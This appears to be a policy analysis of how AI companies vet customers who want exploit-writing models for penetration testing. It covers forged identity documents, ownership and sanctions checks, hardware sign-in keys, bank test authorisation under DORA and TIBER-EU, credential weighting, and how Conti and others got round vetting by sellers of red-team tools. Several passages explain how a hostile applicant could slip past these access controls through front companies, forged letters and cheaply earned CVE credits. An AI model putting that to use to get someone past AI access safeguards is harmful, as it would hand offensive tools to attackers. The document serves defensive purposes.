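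In *FantasyID*, Korshunov, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on digitally altered identity documents. They designed imitation identity cards with the faces of real people, printed them and photographed them with three devices. They then used existing generative AI tools to alter the images as a forger might. When set to wrongly flag 10% of unaltered cards, the detectors missed close to half of the forgeries. These were academic experiments, and a commercial service may do better by also checking the phone and the camera connection.

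Laboratory results may also be too optimistic. According to NIST's *GenAI*, a programme that evaluates deepfake detectors, current systems perform 45–50% worse in real use than in academic tests. That figure measures the drop in performance, not the error rate, so it cannot be used to estimate how many AI-generated faces would get past a particular company's checks.

Even a genuine identity document can contain a manipulated photo. A morph is a portrait that blends two people's faces, and if a government prints one in a passport, both people may be able to pass as its holder. NIST's *FATE MORPH* measures how many morphs detection software misses when it wrongly flags only 0.3% of ordinary photos. Such a strict limit on false alarms suits a check where almost everyone is honest. An AI company that vets people for exploit development has fewer applicants and more to lose from missing a morph,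 so it could accept more false alarms and have staff review them.

*From Forgeries to Foundation Models* includes a formula for ranking systems that reflects this priority:

AVRank = 0.2 × BPCER₁₀ + 0.3 × BPCER₂₀ + 0.5 × BPCER₁₀₀

BPCER is the share of genuine people a system wrongly rejects. The small numbers refer to settings at which the system accepts one attack in 10, 20 or 100. A lower score is better, and half of it depends on the strictest setting. A system therefore ranks badly if it reliably accepts genuine people only when it also lets many attacks through.

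### Checking an organisation and its applicant

Checking that an organisation exists is fairly easy. Anthropic asks for its legal name, address and business registration number. OpenAI asks for the name exactly as it appears in official records, an address and contact information, and may also request a tax or registration number and official documents. OpenAI may compare these details with business registers or tax records. A match shows that someone has registered an organisation with those details, but not that the organisation does any penetration testing.

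Registering a company can be quick and cheap, so a state-linked group could create one just to apply. Anthropic makes this slower by requiring small testing firms that lack well-known credentials to provide a business registration at least a year old and evidence of their work to get Red Team Access.

Registration details are weak evidence that the applicant belongs to the organisation. Many registers are public, so the second customer could copy the genuine testing firm's name, address and number. An email address at the firm's own domain is better evidence, because the firm decides who gets one. Anthropic tells organisations to apply from such an address if they have one. However, an attacker may have broken into an employee's mailbox or bought a domain that looks like the firm's. To catch a lookalike domain, reviewers should find the firm's real domain themselves and not rely on the one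 in the application.

An organisation can also prove that it controls the domain itself, which OpenAI offers as a general feature for managing sign-in. The organisation adds a piece of text, called a TXT record, to the domain's public settings, which only someone who administers the domain should be able to do. According to OpenAI's *Troubleshooting SSO, workspace access, and domain verification*, the organisation has seven days to add the record, and a completed verification does not expire. The check therefore shows that the organisation controlled the domain when it was verified, but the domain could later pass to someone else.

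An employee may still lack the authority to apply. For example, a junior tester might want an exploit-writing model without telling the managers who would be responsible for its use. OpenAI may ask for information showing that the applicant can act for the organisation. Anthropic accepts an organisation's application only from an owner or administrator of its Claude account. This is weaker evidence of authority, because the administrator may be just the person who opened the account. A reviewer could settle most doubts by finding the firm's contact details in an independent source and asking the firm whether it had applied.

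### Who controls the organisation

A firm can have a real registration, a real domain and an authorised applicant while someone else secretly directs it. Banks deal with this by identifying the beneficial owners. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) announced a rule barring organisations whose ownership subjects them to control from places where Anthropic does not offer its products, such as China, even if they operate elsewhere. This includes any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in those places. Anthropic's reason was that governments there can legally compel such companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services.

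A company can control a customer through a chain of owners even when its indirect stake is below half. Suppose a company in an unsupported region owns 70% of a holding company in Singapore, which owns 60% of a testing firm in Ireland. The first company's indirect stake in the testing firm is only 42% (70% of 60%). But it can outvote the other owners of the holding company, which can outvote the other owners of the testing firm, so it controls the firm. Anthropic's rule should probably exclude the firm, since the rule covers control in general and gives majority ownership only as one case. To apply the rule, though, Anthropic would have to know the owners at every layer.

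Anthropic does not explain how it finds this out. The information it tells applicants to its cyber programme to prepare does not include a list of owners. OpenAI's published requirements for verifying a business do not mention owners either, although they allow for "compliance or risk screening". Either company may ask more questions during a review or buy ownership records from a data provider. But judging by what they publish, both have much clearer procedures for establishing that a firm exists than for establishing who controls it. This is a serious gap in the bank example, because the second customer's ties to a state are the main reason to refuse it.

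Ownership also matters for sanctions screening. Governments publish lists of people and organisations that businesses generally may not deal with. A company screens a customer by comparing these lists with the names of the applicant, the applicant's firm, and the firm's directors and owners. It must allow for different spellings, since a Korean or Russian name can have several forms in the Latin alphabet. A common name may produce a false match, which a reviewer can often resolve with a date of birth or an address. The company must also repeat the comparison, because governments keep adding names.

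A clear result means only that none of the names the company checked was on the lists that day. A new front company is unlikely to be on them, and a company cannot screen a firm's owners until it has identified them. OpenAI does not specify whether its compliance screening includes sanctions lists. OpenAI says in its troubleshooting guide that it limits Daybreak to certain regions, but location alone would not reveal foreign owners.

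### Keeping the approved account out of other hands

Approving a customer offers little protection if someone else can take over the account. A state-linked group that fails the checks might try to steal the login of a researcher who passed them. If it succeeded, it would have the researcher's access, and its requests would appear to come from someone the AI company trusts.

OpenAI requires anyone with individual Daybreak access to have at least one physical security key, a small device that plugs into a computer or connects wirelessly to a phone. OpenAI explained in *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026) that verified defenders needed its strongest account protections because it was giving them more capable and permissive models. Advanced Account Security originally allowed passkeys stored in software. When OpenAI later made a physical key compulsory for individual Daybreak users,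 it gave existing users until 1 October 2026 to comply.

The key holds a secret number. When the user signs in, the website sends a random challenge, and the key uses the secret to produce a signature that the website can check. The signature works only for the real website's address, so a fake sign-in page cannot collect anything an attacker could reuse. A software passkey works the same way, but an online account may copy it to the user's other devices, and an attacker could break into that account. The secret in a qualifying physical key cannot leave the device. When a user registers a key, OpenAI also checks signed information from the key about its model.

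The setting disables passwords, text-message codes and ordinary email recovery to stop attackers from getting around strong sign-in by claiming to have forgotten a password. Someone who loses all their sign-in keys can use a saved recovery key, but then has to wait 48 hours, and OpenAI's support staff cannot bypass the process. A user who turns off the setting or removes their last qualifying key can lose Daybreak approval, and has to verify their identity again to regain it.

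Requiring hardware-backed passkeys should also make it harder to sell access. Yubico's *OpenAI mandates hardware-backed passkeys for Trusted Access Cyber members* argues that the requirement disrupts criminals who create, check and resell compromised accounts. Yubico sells these keys and has a partnership with OpenAI, but the argument is sound for stolen accounts. It is weaker for researchers who willingly sell access, since they can hand over the key or sign in for the buyer. But they cannot copy the key for dozens of buyers, as they could a password.

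In April, OpenAI let organisations attest that their own sign-in system resists phishing (tricking people into giving away their login details) instead of using the individual setting. For GPT-6 Cyber, it also accepts API requests only from internet addresses on an approved list, so an attacker with stolen credentials would also need access to the organisation's network. Anthropic currently requires organisations with Defense Access to attest that they use multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password). From 15 December 2026, that second proof must resist phishing.

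Anthropic also restricts API keys, the secret codes that let software use an account without a person signing in. Anyone who finds a leaked key can use it until it expires. On Anthropic's developer platform, Defense Access allows only keys that expire within seven days, and from 15 December it will allow none. Red Team and Specialized Access already require organisations to turn API keys off. Anthropic's systems can enforce these settings, but it relies on the organisation's word for some other requirements, such as background checks on staff.

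An AI company's own mistakes can also undermine its checks. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process for individual Daybreak Blue users. It removed access from the affected accounts and told their owners to verify again.

### Customers who arrive through another company

Many customers use a model through a cloud provider or another company's product. The AI company may then see an account number without knowing who is behind it.

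Anthropic deals with this by linking accounts. For example, an applicant from the bank that uses Claude through Microsoft signs in to Anthropic's verification portal and enters the identifier of the bank's cloud account. Since someone else could have copied that identifier, the applicant then runs a command or completes a setup step inside the account to show that they administer it. Anthropic can then attach its approval of the bank to the right cloud account. An approved organisation can link further accounts without a new application, but it has to link each one before using the programme there. Customers of other platforms built on Claude ask the platform for an enrolment link and confirm the connection in Anthropic's portal. They can get Defense Access or Red Team Access this way, but not Specialized Access.

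A linked account can still hide the real user, because a reseller could pass every check and then relay requests from people the AI company has never vetted. OpenAI forbids Daybreak customers from reselling access, relaying other people's requests or building the access into products for outsiders, and it directs companies that want to serve customers to a separate partner programme. Anthropic approves client work separately, one service or product at a time, and so far considers only those whose customers cannot direct the model or see its raw answers. The testing firm could apply to use Claude for a client and deliver a report that its staff have reviewed, but it could not let the client type requests. If the firm follows this rule, Anthropic does not have to check every client as though it were a user.

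Anthropic's ownership rule also applies to customers who come through cloud providers, as Outlook Business' *Anthropic Bars Companies Majority-Owned by Chinese Entities from Buying its AI Services* reports. Otherwise, a barred company could buy the same model from a cloud provider. Linking accounts helps Anthropic identify the company using the model, but Anthropic still has to find out who owns that company.

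## Checking the intended use and the permission to test

Suppose both customers in the bank example pass the identity checks. The testing firm is genuine, and the state-linked group has applied through a registered company with a real director and no visible foreign owner. Both say they will run penetration tests for financial clients. The AI company still has to find out what each customer plans to do with the model and whether the bank has agreed to it.

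### A statement the customer could break

Anthropic asks applicants to describe what their team does and how it will use Claude. OpenAI may ask which defensive work an applicant wants to support. An applicant to either company could reply, "We test the security of financial institutions and want to work faster." Almost any later request would fit that answer, so if the customer started attacking a payment system, the AI company could not point to a promise the customer had broken.

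A useful statement of intended use contains facts that a reviewer can check now and that later requests could contradict. For a four-week test of the bank, it might include the following.

| | Too vague | Specific enough to check |
|---|---|---|
| Client | Financial institutions | The bank's legal name and the official who approved the test |
| Systems | Web and network infrastructure | The online banking website and its login server, at listed addresses, but not the live payment system |
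| Techniques | Standard penetration testing | Writing exploits and attacking passwords on test accounts, but not sending deceptive emails to customers |
| Dates | Ongoing | 11 January to 5 February 2027 |
| Staff | Our team | Four named testers, each with their own account |
| Findings | Confidential | A report to the bank, deletion of any passwords found, and a private warning to the maker of any faulty software |
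| What the AI will do | Assist our testers | Read the bank's code and write exploits, which a tester runs by hand |

A reviewer can look up who registered the addresses and ask the bank about the dates. If the customer asks for help with the payment system in January, or is still attacking the login server in March, the request conflicts with the statement. That alone does not make the customer hostile, because banks extend tests and add systems, but the AI company can ask the customer about the specific conflict. The customer needs an easy way to update the statement before the work changes.

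The last row needs the most thought because a model that only reads code can do little damage by itself, whereas an agent connected to the bank's network could reach a system nobody meant to test. The statement should say whether the model gives advice, writes code that a person runs, or acts on the bank's systems directly. If it acts directly, the statement should name the person who can stop it.

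The state-linked group could fill in every row and still be lying. But it would have to name a real bank, which could deny the story, or invent a client, whose existence a reviewer could check.

### What the bank agrees to

For an ordinary test, the bank and the testing firm sign a contract that covers the service, the price, confidentiality and who pays if something breaks. The bank also signs a letter of authorization, which gives the firm permission to attack named systems between certain dates. Without that permission, the test could be a crime. Some banks combine the two documents.

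The scope, or list of systems, should include those the testers must leave alone as well as those they may attack. Suppose a tester breaks into a bank's login server and finds a password for the payment system. The tester needs to know whether to use the password, record it and move on, or stop and call the bank. OpenAI's rules treat dual-use work "in excess of granted authorization" as abuse, so a firm with valid permission for the login server could still break those rules by continuing into the payment system.

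The bank can give permission only for systems it has authority over. Its website may run on a cloud company's servers, and a supplier may operate its payment software. Even a genuine letter from the bank's head of security may not cover the supplier's machines, so a reviewer should check that the person who signed the letter had authority over every system on the list.

The letter should also name an emergency contact at the bank whom the testers can reach at any hour, and state when they must stop. For example, under TIBER-EU, the European Central Bank (2025) framework for imitating real attacks on financial institutions, a small group inside the bank called the control team runs the test without telling the bank's defenders. The control team can halt the test at any time if it fears damage. The bank also places trusted people at the top of its chain for reporting incidents, so that a defender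 who spots the attack does not end up calling the police.

Under the ECB framework, the contract should also forbid testers from destroying equipment without authorization, deliberately interrupting critical services, adding systems outside the scope, disclosing results without permission, or blackmailing, threatening or bribing staff. An AI company could ask customers to include the same prohibitions in a statement of intended use, since a firm that has signed such a contract has already accepted them.

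### How regulators control bank tests

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires certain financial institutions to undergo a threat-led penetration test at least every three years. Testers imitate the attackers most likely to target that institution, and they attack the live systems behind its critical services. The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), which follows the TIBER-EU method. A public authority supervises each test in the following order:

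1. The authority notifies the bank, which has three months to name the person in charge and choose a code name for the test.
2. Within six months of the notification, the bank submits the scope. Its management body must approve the scope first, and then the authority must do so.
3. Before hiring outside testers, the bank shows the authority evidence that they qualify. It cannot hire them if the authority finds that they do not.
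4. The testers write a plan that lists their targets, goals, schedule, and permitted and forbidden techniques. The bank and the authority both have to approve it.
5. The testers attack for at least 12 weeks and report every week. Any change to the targets or dates needs approval from the bank's control team lead and the authority's test managers.

The rules set high requirements for outside testers:

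- the firm provides at least five references from earlier penetration tests and red team exercises;
- a manager with at least five years' experience leads the team;
- at least two more testers have two years' experience each;
- the team members have taken part in at least five earlier assignments between them;
- professional indemnity insurance fully covers the firm, including for misconduct and negligence.

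DORA itself also requires independent assurance that the firm manages the risks of testing properly, and either accreditation or a formal code of conduct. In exceptional circumstances, a bank can hire testers who don't meet some of the Commission's requirements, but it must reduce the resulting risk and record how it did so. The largest banks, which the ECB supervises directly, may use only outside testers. A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA* (2025) reports that in November 2025 the ECB published a guide to these banks' mandatory tests.

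The UK has run a similar scheme, CBEST, since 2014. American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* reports that regulators require CBEST tests of institutions that matter to the whole financial sector. According to the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, the regulator oversees the test from start to finish, and the bank must hire a testing company with CBEST accreditation. The regulator must also approve anyone the bank adds to the small group that knows about the test. That group can include outside suppliers that run important systems for the bank.

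These schemes are a good example for AI companies to follow. Someone other than the tester and the bank has examined the plan, which makes it very hard for a dishonest tester to invent a test. The paperwork also contains nearly everything in the table above. The EU test plan covers targets, techniques and dates, and the bank has a record of the testers' experience. The main omission is what an AI model will do, which the EU rules do not require the plan to describe. A firm preparing a regulated test could therefore write a detailed statement for an AI company in an hour or so.

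The Commission's rules also require testers to have "scope and date kill switches", which disable their tools outside the agreed systems or dates. Testers must also remove any malicious software they installed and securely delete the passwords they obtained. A firm that lets an AI agent act on a bank's systems could limit it in a similar way, with login details that expire on the last day of the test.

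Most tests have no such supervision. DORA also requires financial institutions, other than the very smallest, to test the systems behind their critical services at least once a year, but the authority does not have to approve each test. Many organisations that hire testers are not banks. For these tests, the AI company has only the testing firm's account and whatever the client is willing to confirm.

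### Confirming permission without exposing the test

A copy of the letter of authorization is the easiest evidence to request, but it is weak if it comes from the applicant. The state-linked group could forge a letter with the bank's logo and a phone number that one of its own members answers, so a reviewer who called that number would not learn whether the letter is genuine. The group could also steal a real letter from a testing firm and change the dates.

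The AI company should find the bank's contact details itself. The reviewer takes the names of the bank and the signatory from the letter, then looks up the bank's main number on its official website or in a regulator's register and asks the switchboard for the signatory by name. If the group invented the signatory, the bank will have no such employee. If it used a real executive's name, the executive will say they never signed it. If the letter is genuine, the reviewer can check the firm's name, the systems and the dates with the signatory, and ask whether the bank knows that the firm will use an AI model.

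This call could ruin the test if the reviewer asks the wrong person. A reviewer might naturally call the bank's security department, which employs the defenders whom the testers want to surprise. Under the Commission's rules, only the control team, the bank's management body, the testers, the authority and the firm that researches likely attackers may have information about the test, and only as much as they need. The rules do not mention AI companies. The reviewer can greatly reduce the risk by asking for one person by name and mentioning the test only to that person.

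The ECB's *TIBER-EU Guidance for Service Provider Procurement* (2025) recommends that a testing firm use a code name for the bank even when preparing its price quotation, because the firm's employees may know someone on the bank's security team and could reveal the test. An AI company's reviewers may also know someone there, so the company could keep the bank's real name in a restricted file and use the code name everywhere else.

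Even if the application gives the client a code name, the AI company can soon identify it, because the testers' prompts will contain the bank's web addresses, code and perhaps passwords. Sharing this information can put the testing firm in breach of its contract with the bank. The ECB's model checklist allows only people who need the bank's information to access it, and requires an agreement on data transfers if anyone processes or can view the data outside the European Economic Area. Anthropic stores prompts and answers from everyone in its programme who has no exemption, so that it can look for misuse. A firm that pastes in the bank's code without asking may be giving Anthropic information that the bank never agreed to share.

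The bank and the firm can solve both problems in the contract. They could add a short clause that names the AI model, specifies what data the firm may give it, and names an official who will answer the AI company's questions. In a regulated test, the authority might also agree to confirm that the test is genuine. The Commission wants its test managers to be the single point of contact for tests, but they have no duty to answer an AI company, and the secrecy rules apply to them as well.

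A reviewer can sometimes confirm permission from a public page, without a phone call. Many companies run bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, and publish a list of systems that anyone may test under certain rules. An independent researcher may therefore find it easier to prove permission than a testing firm with a signed contract and a secretive client.

### How the programmes treat client work

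By default, Anthropic's approval covers only internal use, which means work on the organisation's own code, products and infrastructure, and bug bounty research that it does independently. A bank's in-house red team needs no further approval to test the bank. An outside testing firm needs further approval to do so, even if it already has Red Team Access, and it can apply for that further approval only after Anthropic has approved it for internal use.

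In the usual arrangement, which Anthropic calls a managed service, the client sees only work that the firm's staff have reviewed. Anthropic asks how the service runs, who operates the model and what customers receive. It also asks for a security contact and the name and title of the company officer who signs off. Anthropic aims to decide in about a week, on top of the wait for Red Team Access, so a firm should apply well before it promises a bank a start date. Anthropic can remove a firm from the programme if the firm serves clients without approval.

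Anthropic's published requirements do not mention approving each client or test. A firm with one approved penetration testing service could apparently test the bank in January and an insurer in March without telling Anthropic about either. In-house and government red teams have to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves every test in advance. Anthropic does not list this confirmation among the evidence it requires from testing firms, although Red Team Access covers only authorized tests. Testing firms seem to need this check more, because they always attack someone else's systems, while an in-house team works for the owner of most of the systems it attacks.

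To help show that they do real work, smaller testing firms can give Anthropic a redacted contract, a redacted test report or a client reference from the past 12 months. These do not show that the firm's next client has agreed to be tested, and a redacted contract may leave out the name of the person a reviewer would need to call.

Specialized Access goes further by requiring an applicant to show that it is authorized to test the relevant kind of critical infrastructure. Even then, the evidence may be about the applicant's work in general rather than permission for a particular test.

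OpenAI instead lets customers use Daybreak on systems that they own, operate or have explicit authorization to test. It does not explain how a customer should prove that authorization. It also limits Daybreak to "approved internal use", in line with its ban on passing access to outsiders.

It is unclear what this means for the testing firm. The firm's staff would direct the model and the bank would never use it, so the work could count as internal use of Daybreak on a system the firm is authorized to test. However, OpenAI's help page also rules out using Daybreak for customers. A careful firm would ask OpenAI in writing before using Daybreak on a client's systems. OpenAI could settle the question with one sentence, as Anthropic has done by defining a managed service.

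### Approving the firm or each test

Approving a firm once takes little work and keeps its clients' names out of the AI company's files. This works well if the firm carefully checks that it has permission for every test, and established firms have strong legal reasons to do so. But the AI company learns nothing about individual tests. If a tester uses the firm's approval to attack a former employer, the AI company has no list of current clients to check the target against.

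Approving each test would catch more of these cases, but the number of tests makes this difficult. A firm with 75 approved users, working in teams of three on two-week tests, could complete about 600 tests a year. Even quick checks would take a lot of staff time, and a slow check could last longer than the test itself. A bank that needs a new website tested before the site launches on Monday can't wait two weeks for an AI company to confirm that the bank wants the test. The delay matters much less for regulated tests, which already take months to prepare.

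An AI company could instead approve the firm once and ask it to register each test before starting. Each entry would list the systems, dates and staff, with a code name for the client. Registration could take a few minutes and would not need a reviewer's approval. The AI company would then choose a random sample of clients, and the firm would have to reveal their names so that the company could contact them and confirm that they had given permission.

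Random checks are more likely to catch repeated abuse than a single attack. If the company confirms 5% of tests, a customer that registers ten false ones has about a 40% chance of getting caught (1 − 0.95¹⁰). A customer that registers one has a 5% chance, and the state-linked group may need to register only one.

The company should therefore always confirm permission where a single false entry could do the most harm, including for tests of payment systems, power grids and similar targets, and for the first few tests by any newly approved firm. The company would make few calls to an established firm's clients, but a front company would have to produce a real client at the start. If the bank has not answered by the planned start date, the firm could begin with work that Defense Access covers, such as confirming known vulnerabilities. Exploit development should wait, even in the firm's own laboratory,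 because an exploit written there would work just as well against the bank.

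## Weighing evidence of responsible use

If the bank confirms that it hired the testing firm, the AI company knows that one test is genuine. But approval would let the firm's staff write exploits all year, so the AI company also needs evidence that the firm handles dangerous tools responsibly. Applicants can supply certificates, accreditations, client references and security audits. Some of these show only that the applicant is good at breaking into computers, which may be just as true of the state-linked group.

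### Skill, conduct and custody

Evidence of competence shows that the applicant can do the work well. A tester who has passed a hard practical exam is less likely to crash a bank's login server by accident. Evidence of good conduct shows how the applicant has used the same skills before, such as reporting flaws to the software's maker or doing work that a past client will vouch for. Evidence of safe custody shows that the applicant can keep the tool away from other people, which depends on how staff sign in, which computers they use and who the firm employs.

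An AI company should assess a customer's skill, security and clients separately, because strength in one does not make up for weakness in another. More certificates, for example, would not fix poor security or a lack of honest clients. A state-linked group may have excellent hackers and well-guarded computers but no honest clients. A two-person testing firm may have very satisfied clients but keep its exploits on a laptop that the owner's children use.

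### What Anthropic requires

Anthropic does not ask for certificates or references for Defense Access. For Red Team Access, the required evidence depends on the type of applicant.

| Applicant | Required evidence |
|---|---|
| Testing firm with a recognised credential | One of these, in the firm's own name: a listing as a CVE Numbering Authority, full membership of FIRST, a recent CVE credit, or a testing accreditation such as CREST, CHECK or FedRAMP 3PAO |
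| Smaller testing firm without one | All of these: a business registration at least a year old, public information about its testing services, at least two testers with offensive security certifications, and a redacted statement of work, test report or client reference from the past 12 months |
| In-house red team | Proof of the organisation's security programme; the team's name, leader and approximate size; confirmation that someone with authority approves each test in advance; and either certified team members, public evidence of the team's work or a redacted internal test report |
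| Government red team | The same as an in-house team, but without proof of a security programme |

An organisation can prove that it has a security programme with the cybersecurity section of its latest annual report, or with a paid bug bounty programme that has run for at least a year. It can also use an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, which shows that an auditor has checked how it manages information security, or a SOC 2 Type II audit report, which covers whether its controls worked over a period of months. Operators of critical infrastructure can instead point to a security obligation in their sector, but must also show that they appear in the sector's registry.

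Meeting the requirements does not guarantee approval. A bank that relies on outside testers cannot apply on their behalf, because Anthropic wants the testing firm to submit its own application.

### What the credentials mean

Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is a public catalogue that gives each listed software flaw its own number and can credit the person or firm that found it. Finders usually tell the software's maker privately and give it time to release a fix, so a credit is some evidence of good conduct as well as skill. A CVE Numbering Authority is an organisation that can issue these numbers, often for flaws in its own products.

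FIRST, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, is an international association of teams that deal with cyberattacks. Existing members sponsor new ones, so other security teams have vouched for a full member. Membership relates more to responding to attacks than to carrying out tests.

CREST is a non-profit that accredits testing companies and examines individual testers. CHECK is a British government scheme that approves companies to test public-sector systems. A FedRAMP 3PAO is an accredited company that assesses the security of cloud services for the US government. CREST accreditation, CHECK approval and 3PAO status all require an outside body to examine the firm, which makes them harder to get than a certificate for one employee.

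The OSCP (Offensive Security Certified Professional) is a penetration testing certificate for individuals. Candidates have almost 24 hours to break into a set of practice machines, and then write a report on how they did it. Anthropic also accepts CREST's qualification for individual testers and the GPEN, another penetration testing certificate.

A redacted report is a real test report with the client's name and sensitive details blacked out. A reviewer can use it to judge whether the firm tests carefully and explains its findings well.

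### Which proofs deserve the most weight

A reviewer can compare these proofs by asking whether the issuer can confirm them, how hard they would be to fake, and whether they provide any evidence of intent. In its advice to applicants, Anthropic emphasizes the first question, asking for links to sources it can check independently, such as a public registry or a certification directory. It warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. The name on the evidence must also match the applicant's.

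The table ranks the proofs from strongest to weakest on all three tests together.

| Proof | Can the issuer confirm it? | Cost of faking it | Intent or skill? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CREST or CHECK accreditation | Yes | High, because outsiders examine the firm | Mostly skill, but the firm could lose its accreditation through misconduct |
| Full FIRST membership | Yes | High, because other members vouch for the team | Some evidence of good conduct |
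| Client reference | Yes, if the reviewer finds the client's contact details independently | Moderate, because it takes a real client or an accomplice | The most direct evidence of good conduct |
| CVE credit | Yes | Moderate and falling | Mostly skill |
| OSCP or similar certificate | Yes | Moderate, because someone has to pass the exam | Skill only |
| Redacted report | No | Low, because an AI model can write a convincing one | Mostly skill |

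The ranking depends partly on what the reviewer already knows. If the firm is clearly competent and the only doubt is about its motives, a client reference should move to the top.

Some evidence of responsible use can be much stronger than other evidence. Suppose that 90% of honest firms and 60% of hostile applicants could produce two certified testers. The certificates would then multiply the odds that an applicant is honest by only 1.5 (0.9 ÷ 0.6). If 80% of honest firms but only 8% of hostile applicants could produce a satisfied client whom the reviewer reached independently, a good reference would multiply the odds by 10 (0.8 ÷ 0.08). A third or fourth certificate would add very little, because a group that can recruit two certified testers can probably recruit four.

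Anthropic gives a CVE credit more weight than this ranking does. If a firm has one recent credit, it apparently needs no other evidence of its record. Otherwise, it has to meet four requirements, including a year-old registration. A front company that registered last month could therefore match Anthropic's description by reporting a single flaw under its own name.

A hostile applicant may well be able to show genuine credit for reporting security flaws. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Credits EncryptHub* (2025) reports that Microsoft credited someone with reporting two Windows flaws, under a name that researchers linked to EncryptHub, a hacker who had distributed malicious software through a fake download site. One of the flaws let an attacker bypass a Windows security feature. Microsoft fixed both, so the reports did some good, but the credit gave no indication of what else the finder was doing.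 Paganini (2025), in *The controversial case of the threat actor EncryptHub*, describes the hacker as a conflicted figure who mixed ethical security work with crime.

AI is making CVE credits easier to earn. An applicant could use a public model to find a minor flaw in a little-known program, report it responsibly and present the credit as a track record. Reviewers could ask for several credits spread over a few years, and ask the software makers whether the applicant gave them time to fix the flaws. They could also require a client reference from any applicant whose only credential is a CVE credit.

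A certificate has a similar weakness. The OSCP exam tests whether a candidate can break into a machine, and someone who plans to commit crimes can pass it under their own name. Some trained security professionals have turned to crime after years of honest work. Certificates still help rule out applicants who would be dangerous through incompetence.

### OpenAI's less specific criteria

OpenAI may ask an organisation about its cybersecurity capabilities and for "verification or trust information", but unlike Anthropic, it does not publish a list of the proofs it accepts. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, the identity company Persona may also verify the business, and OpenAI then does its own eligibility and suitability checks. An organisation that wants Daybreak Red asks its OpenAI account representative.

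Keeping the criteria for Red private fits poorly with OpenAI's stated aims. In April, OpenAI argued for clear, objective criteria and said it wanted to expand access based on evidence and "real signals of trust" rather than manual decisions. Applicants still can't tell whether CREST accreditation would count for more than a list of CVE credits. This secrecy makes it harder for an attacker to assemble the right documents, but also harder for an honest firm to prepare and for outsiders to judge whether OpenAI treats applicants consistently.

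OpenAI values a good record in at least one related programme. Its *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) announced $10 million in credits for using its models and sought teams with a proven record of finding and fixing vulnerabilities in open-source software and critical infrastructure. Fixing flaws is better evidence of good conduct than finding them, since an attacker has little reason to fix them.

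OpenAI acknowledges in its application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, that asking for identification and a professional use case will not prevent all misuse. It also relies on other safeguards.

The onboarding guide also helps clarify whether a testing firm can use Daybreak for client work. It defines internal use as work by an organisation's own authorised team and excludes "externally offered security services". The bank's in-house red team could therefore use Daybreak to test the bank, but the outside testing firm probably could not, however good its references.

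### Promising a control and proving it

Good conduct is of limited value if a thief can use the firm's account. For Red Team Access, Anthropic requires an organisation to attest, meaning formally state, that it has the following controls:

- sign-in that resists phishing;
- API keys that the organisation replaces at least every seven days;
- accounts on the company's own domain, which it can close when someone leaves;
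- devices that the organisation controls;
- limits on outbound network traffic, which make it harder to send exploits or stolen data elsewhere;
- background checks on staff.

Specialized Access adds single sign-on, which lets the organisation manage all its users' logins in one place, and managed devices with malware protection. At both levels, an organisation can give access only to members of the team named in its application.

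The requirement for seven-day keys is confusing because an organisation at either level must also turn off API keys, so it would have none to replace.

Stricter rules on sign-in and API keys take effect on 15 December 2026. They will close an easy route into Defense Access, which an organisation can give to many more people. Anthropic recommends replacing API keys with Workload Identity Federation, in which a program proves its identity through a system the organisation already uses and receives a temporary credential, so there is no permanent key to leak.

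An attestation has some value because it makes an honest firm check its own arrangements and gives Anthropic a clear reason to withdraw access if it proves false. But a dishonest applicant can easily make the same statement, and a manager may sign it in good faith without knowing that one tester still works from a home computer.

OpenAI accepts an organisation's word that its sign-in resists phishing, but an individual Daybreak user's physical security key has to prove which model it is. Engineers also call this "attestation", though here the word means cryptographic proof rather than a promise. OpenAI currently rejects two models made by TrustKey. An individual malware analyst might therefore have to provide stronger proof than a large company with hundreds of users.

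AI companies could verify more of these controls. An organisation's sign-in system can report how each user signed in, and a certificate installed on a company laptop can show that a request came from it. Background checks are harder to verify without collecting sensitive information about staff, but an auditor could confirm that the firm carries them out. Anthropic already accepts SOC 2 Type II reports from in-house teams as proof of a security programme. It could ask testing firms for a similar report, although an audit would be expensive for a small firm.

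### How sellers of attack tools vet buyers

Companies that sell software to red teams have dealt with these questions for years. Fortra sells Cobalt Strike, which imitates the techniques of an advanced attacker inside a network. Fortra screens every order and trial request for signs of deception and assesses whether the buyer has a plausible use for the product. It also checks those for export against US government lists of prohibited parties, and requires some customers to sign a statement of permitted uses. The trial version is worse at evading defences than the licensed one, which puts a customer identifier in the files it generates.

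MDSec, a British security company, vets buyers of its rival tool more strictly. According to MDSec's *Nighthawk*, the company asks for the buyer's registration details, the locations of its users and documents about the intended use. It also asks for the name of the ultimate beneficial owner, which the AI companies' published requirements do not include. MDSec meets most prospective buyers in a two-hour online demonstration. It sells only to countries covered by its existing export licences and, because of this rule, has turned away more enquiries than it has accepted.

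MDSec sells at least three Nighthawk licences at a time, which excludes people who work alone. It argues that the price and the minimum order limit its buyers mainly to serious, established teams. As with AI subscriptions, though, the price would not keep out a state-linked group. MDSec's restriction on trials is better targeted. Prospective buyers can try Nighthawk only in a laboratory that MDSec hosts, where it can limit what they take away.

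### What leaked and stolen copies showed

Attackers have got around this vetting by buying through someone else. Krebs on Security (2022) examined leaked chats from Conti, a ransomware group that spent $60,000 on a valid Cobalt Strike licence in 2021. About half apparently went on the licence itself and the rest to a legitimate company that secretly bought it for the group. Checking that company's registration would not have revealed the problem, and the company might have had good references too. Fortra's vetting did hinder Conti, since the purchase took months and cost twice the normal price, but a state-linked group could easily pay the extra $30,000.

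Criminals may also have posed as legitimate buyers. SC Media reports that the head of AdvIntel, a security company, claimed former Conti members set up fake US companies to obtain Brute Ratel, another attack-testing tool. But Brute Ratel's developer blamed a leak by a customer's aggrieved employee. Better checks on companies would stop a fake buyer, but not a leak by an employee of a real one.

Genuine customers have also lost control of these tools. The Hacker News (2025) reports that a company that had recently bought Shellter, a tool that helps software evade detection, leaked its copy. Criminals then used it to spread data-stealing programs. Shellter's makers said their "rigorous vetting process" had prevented such incidents since February 2023.

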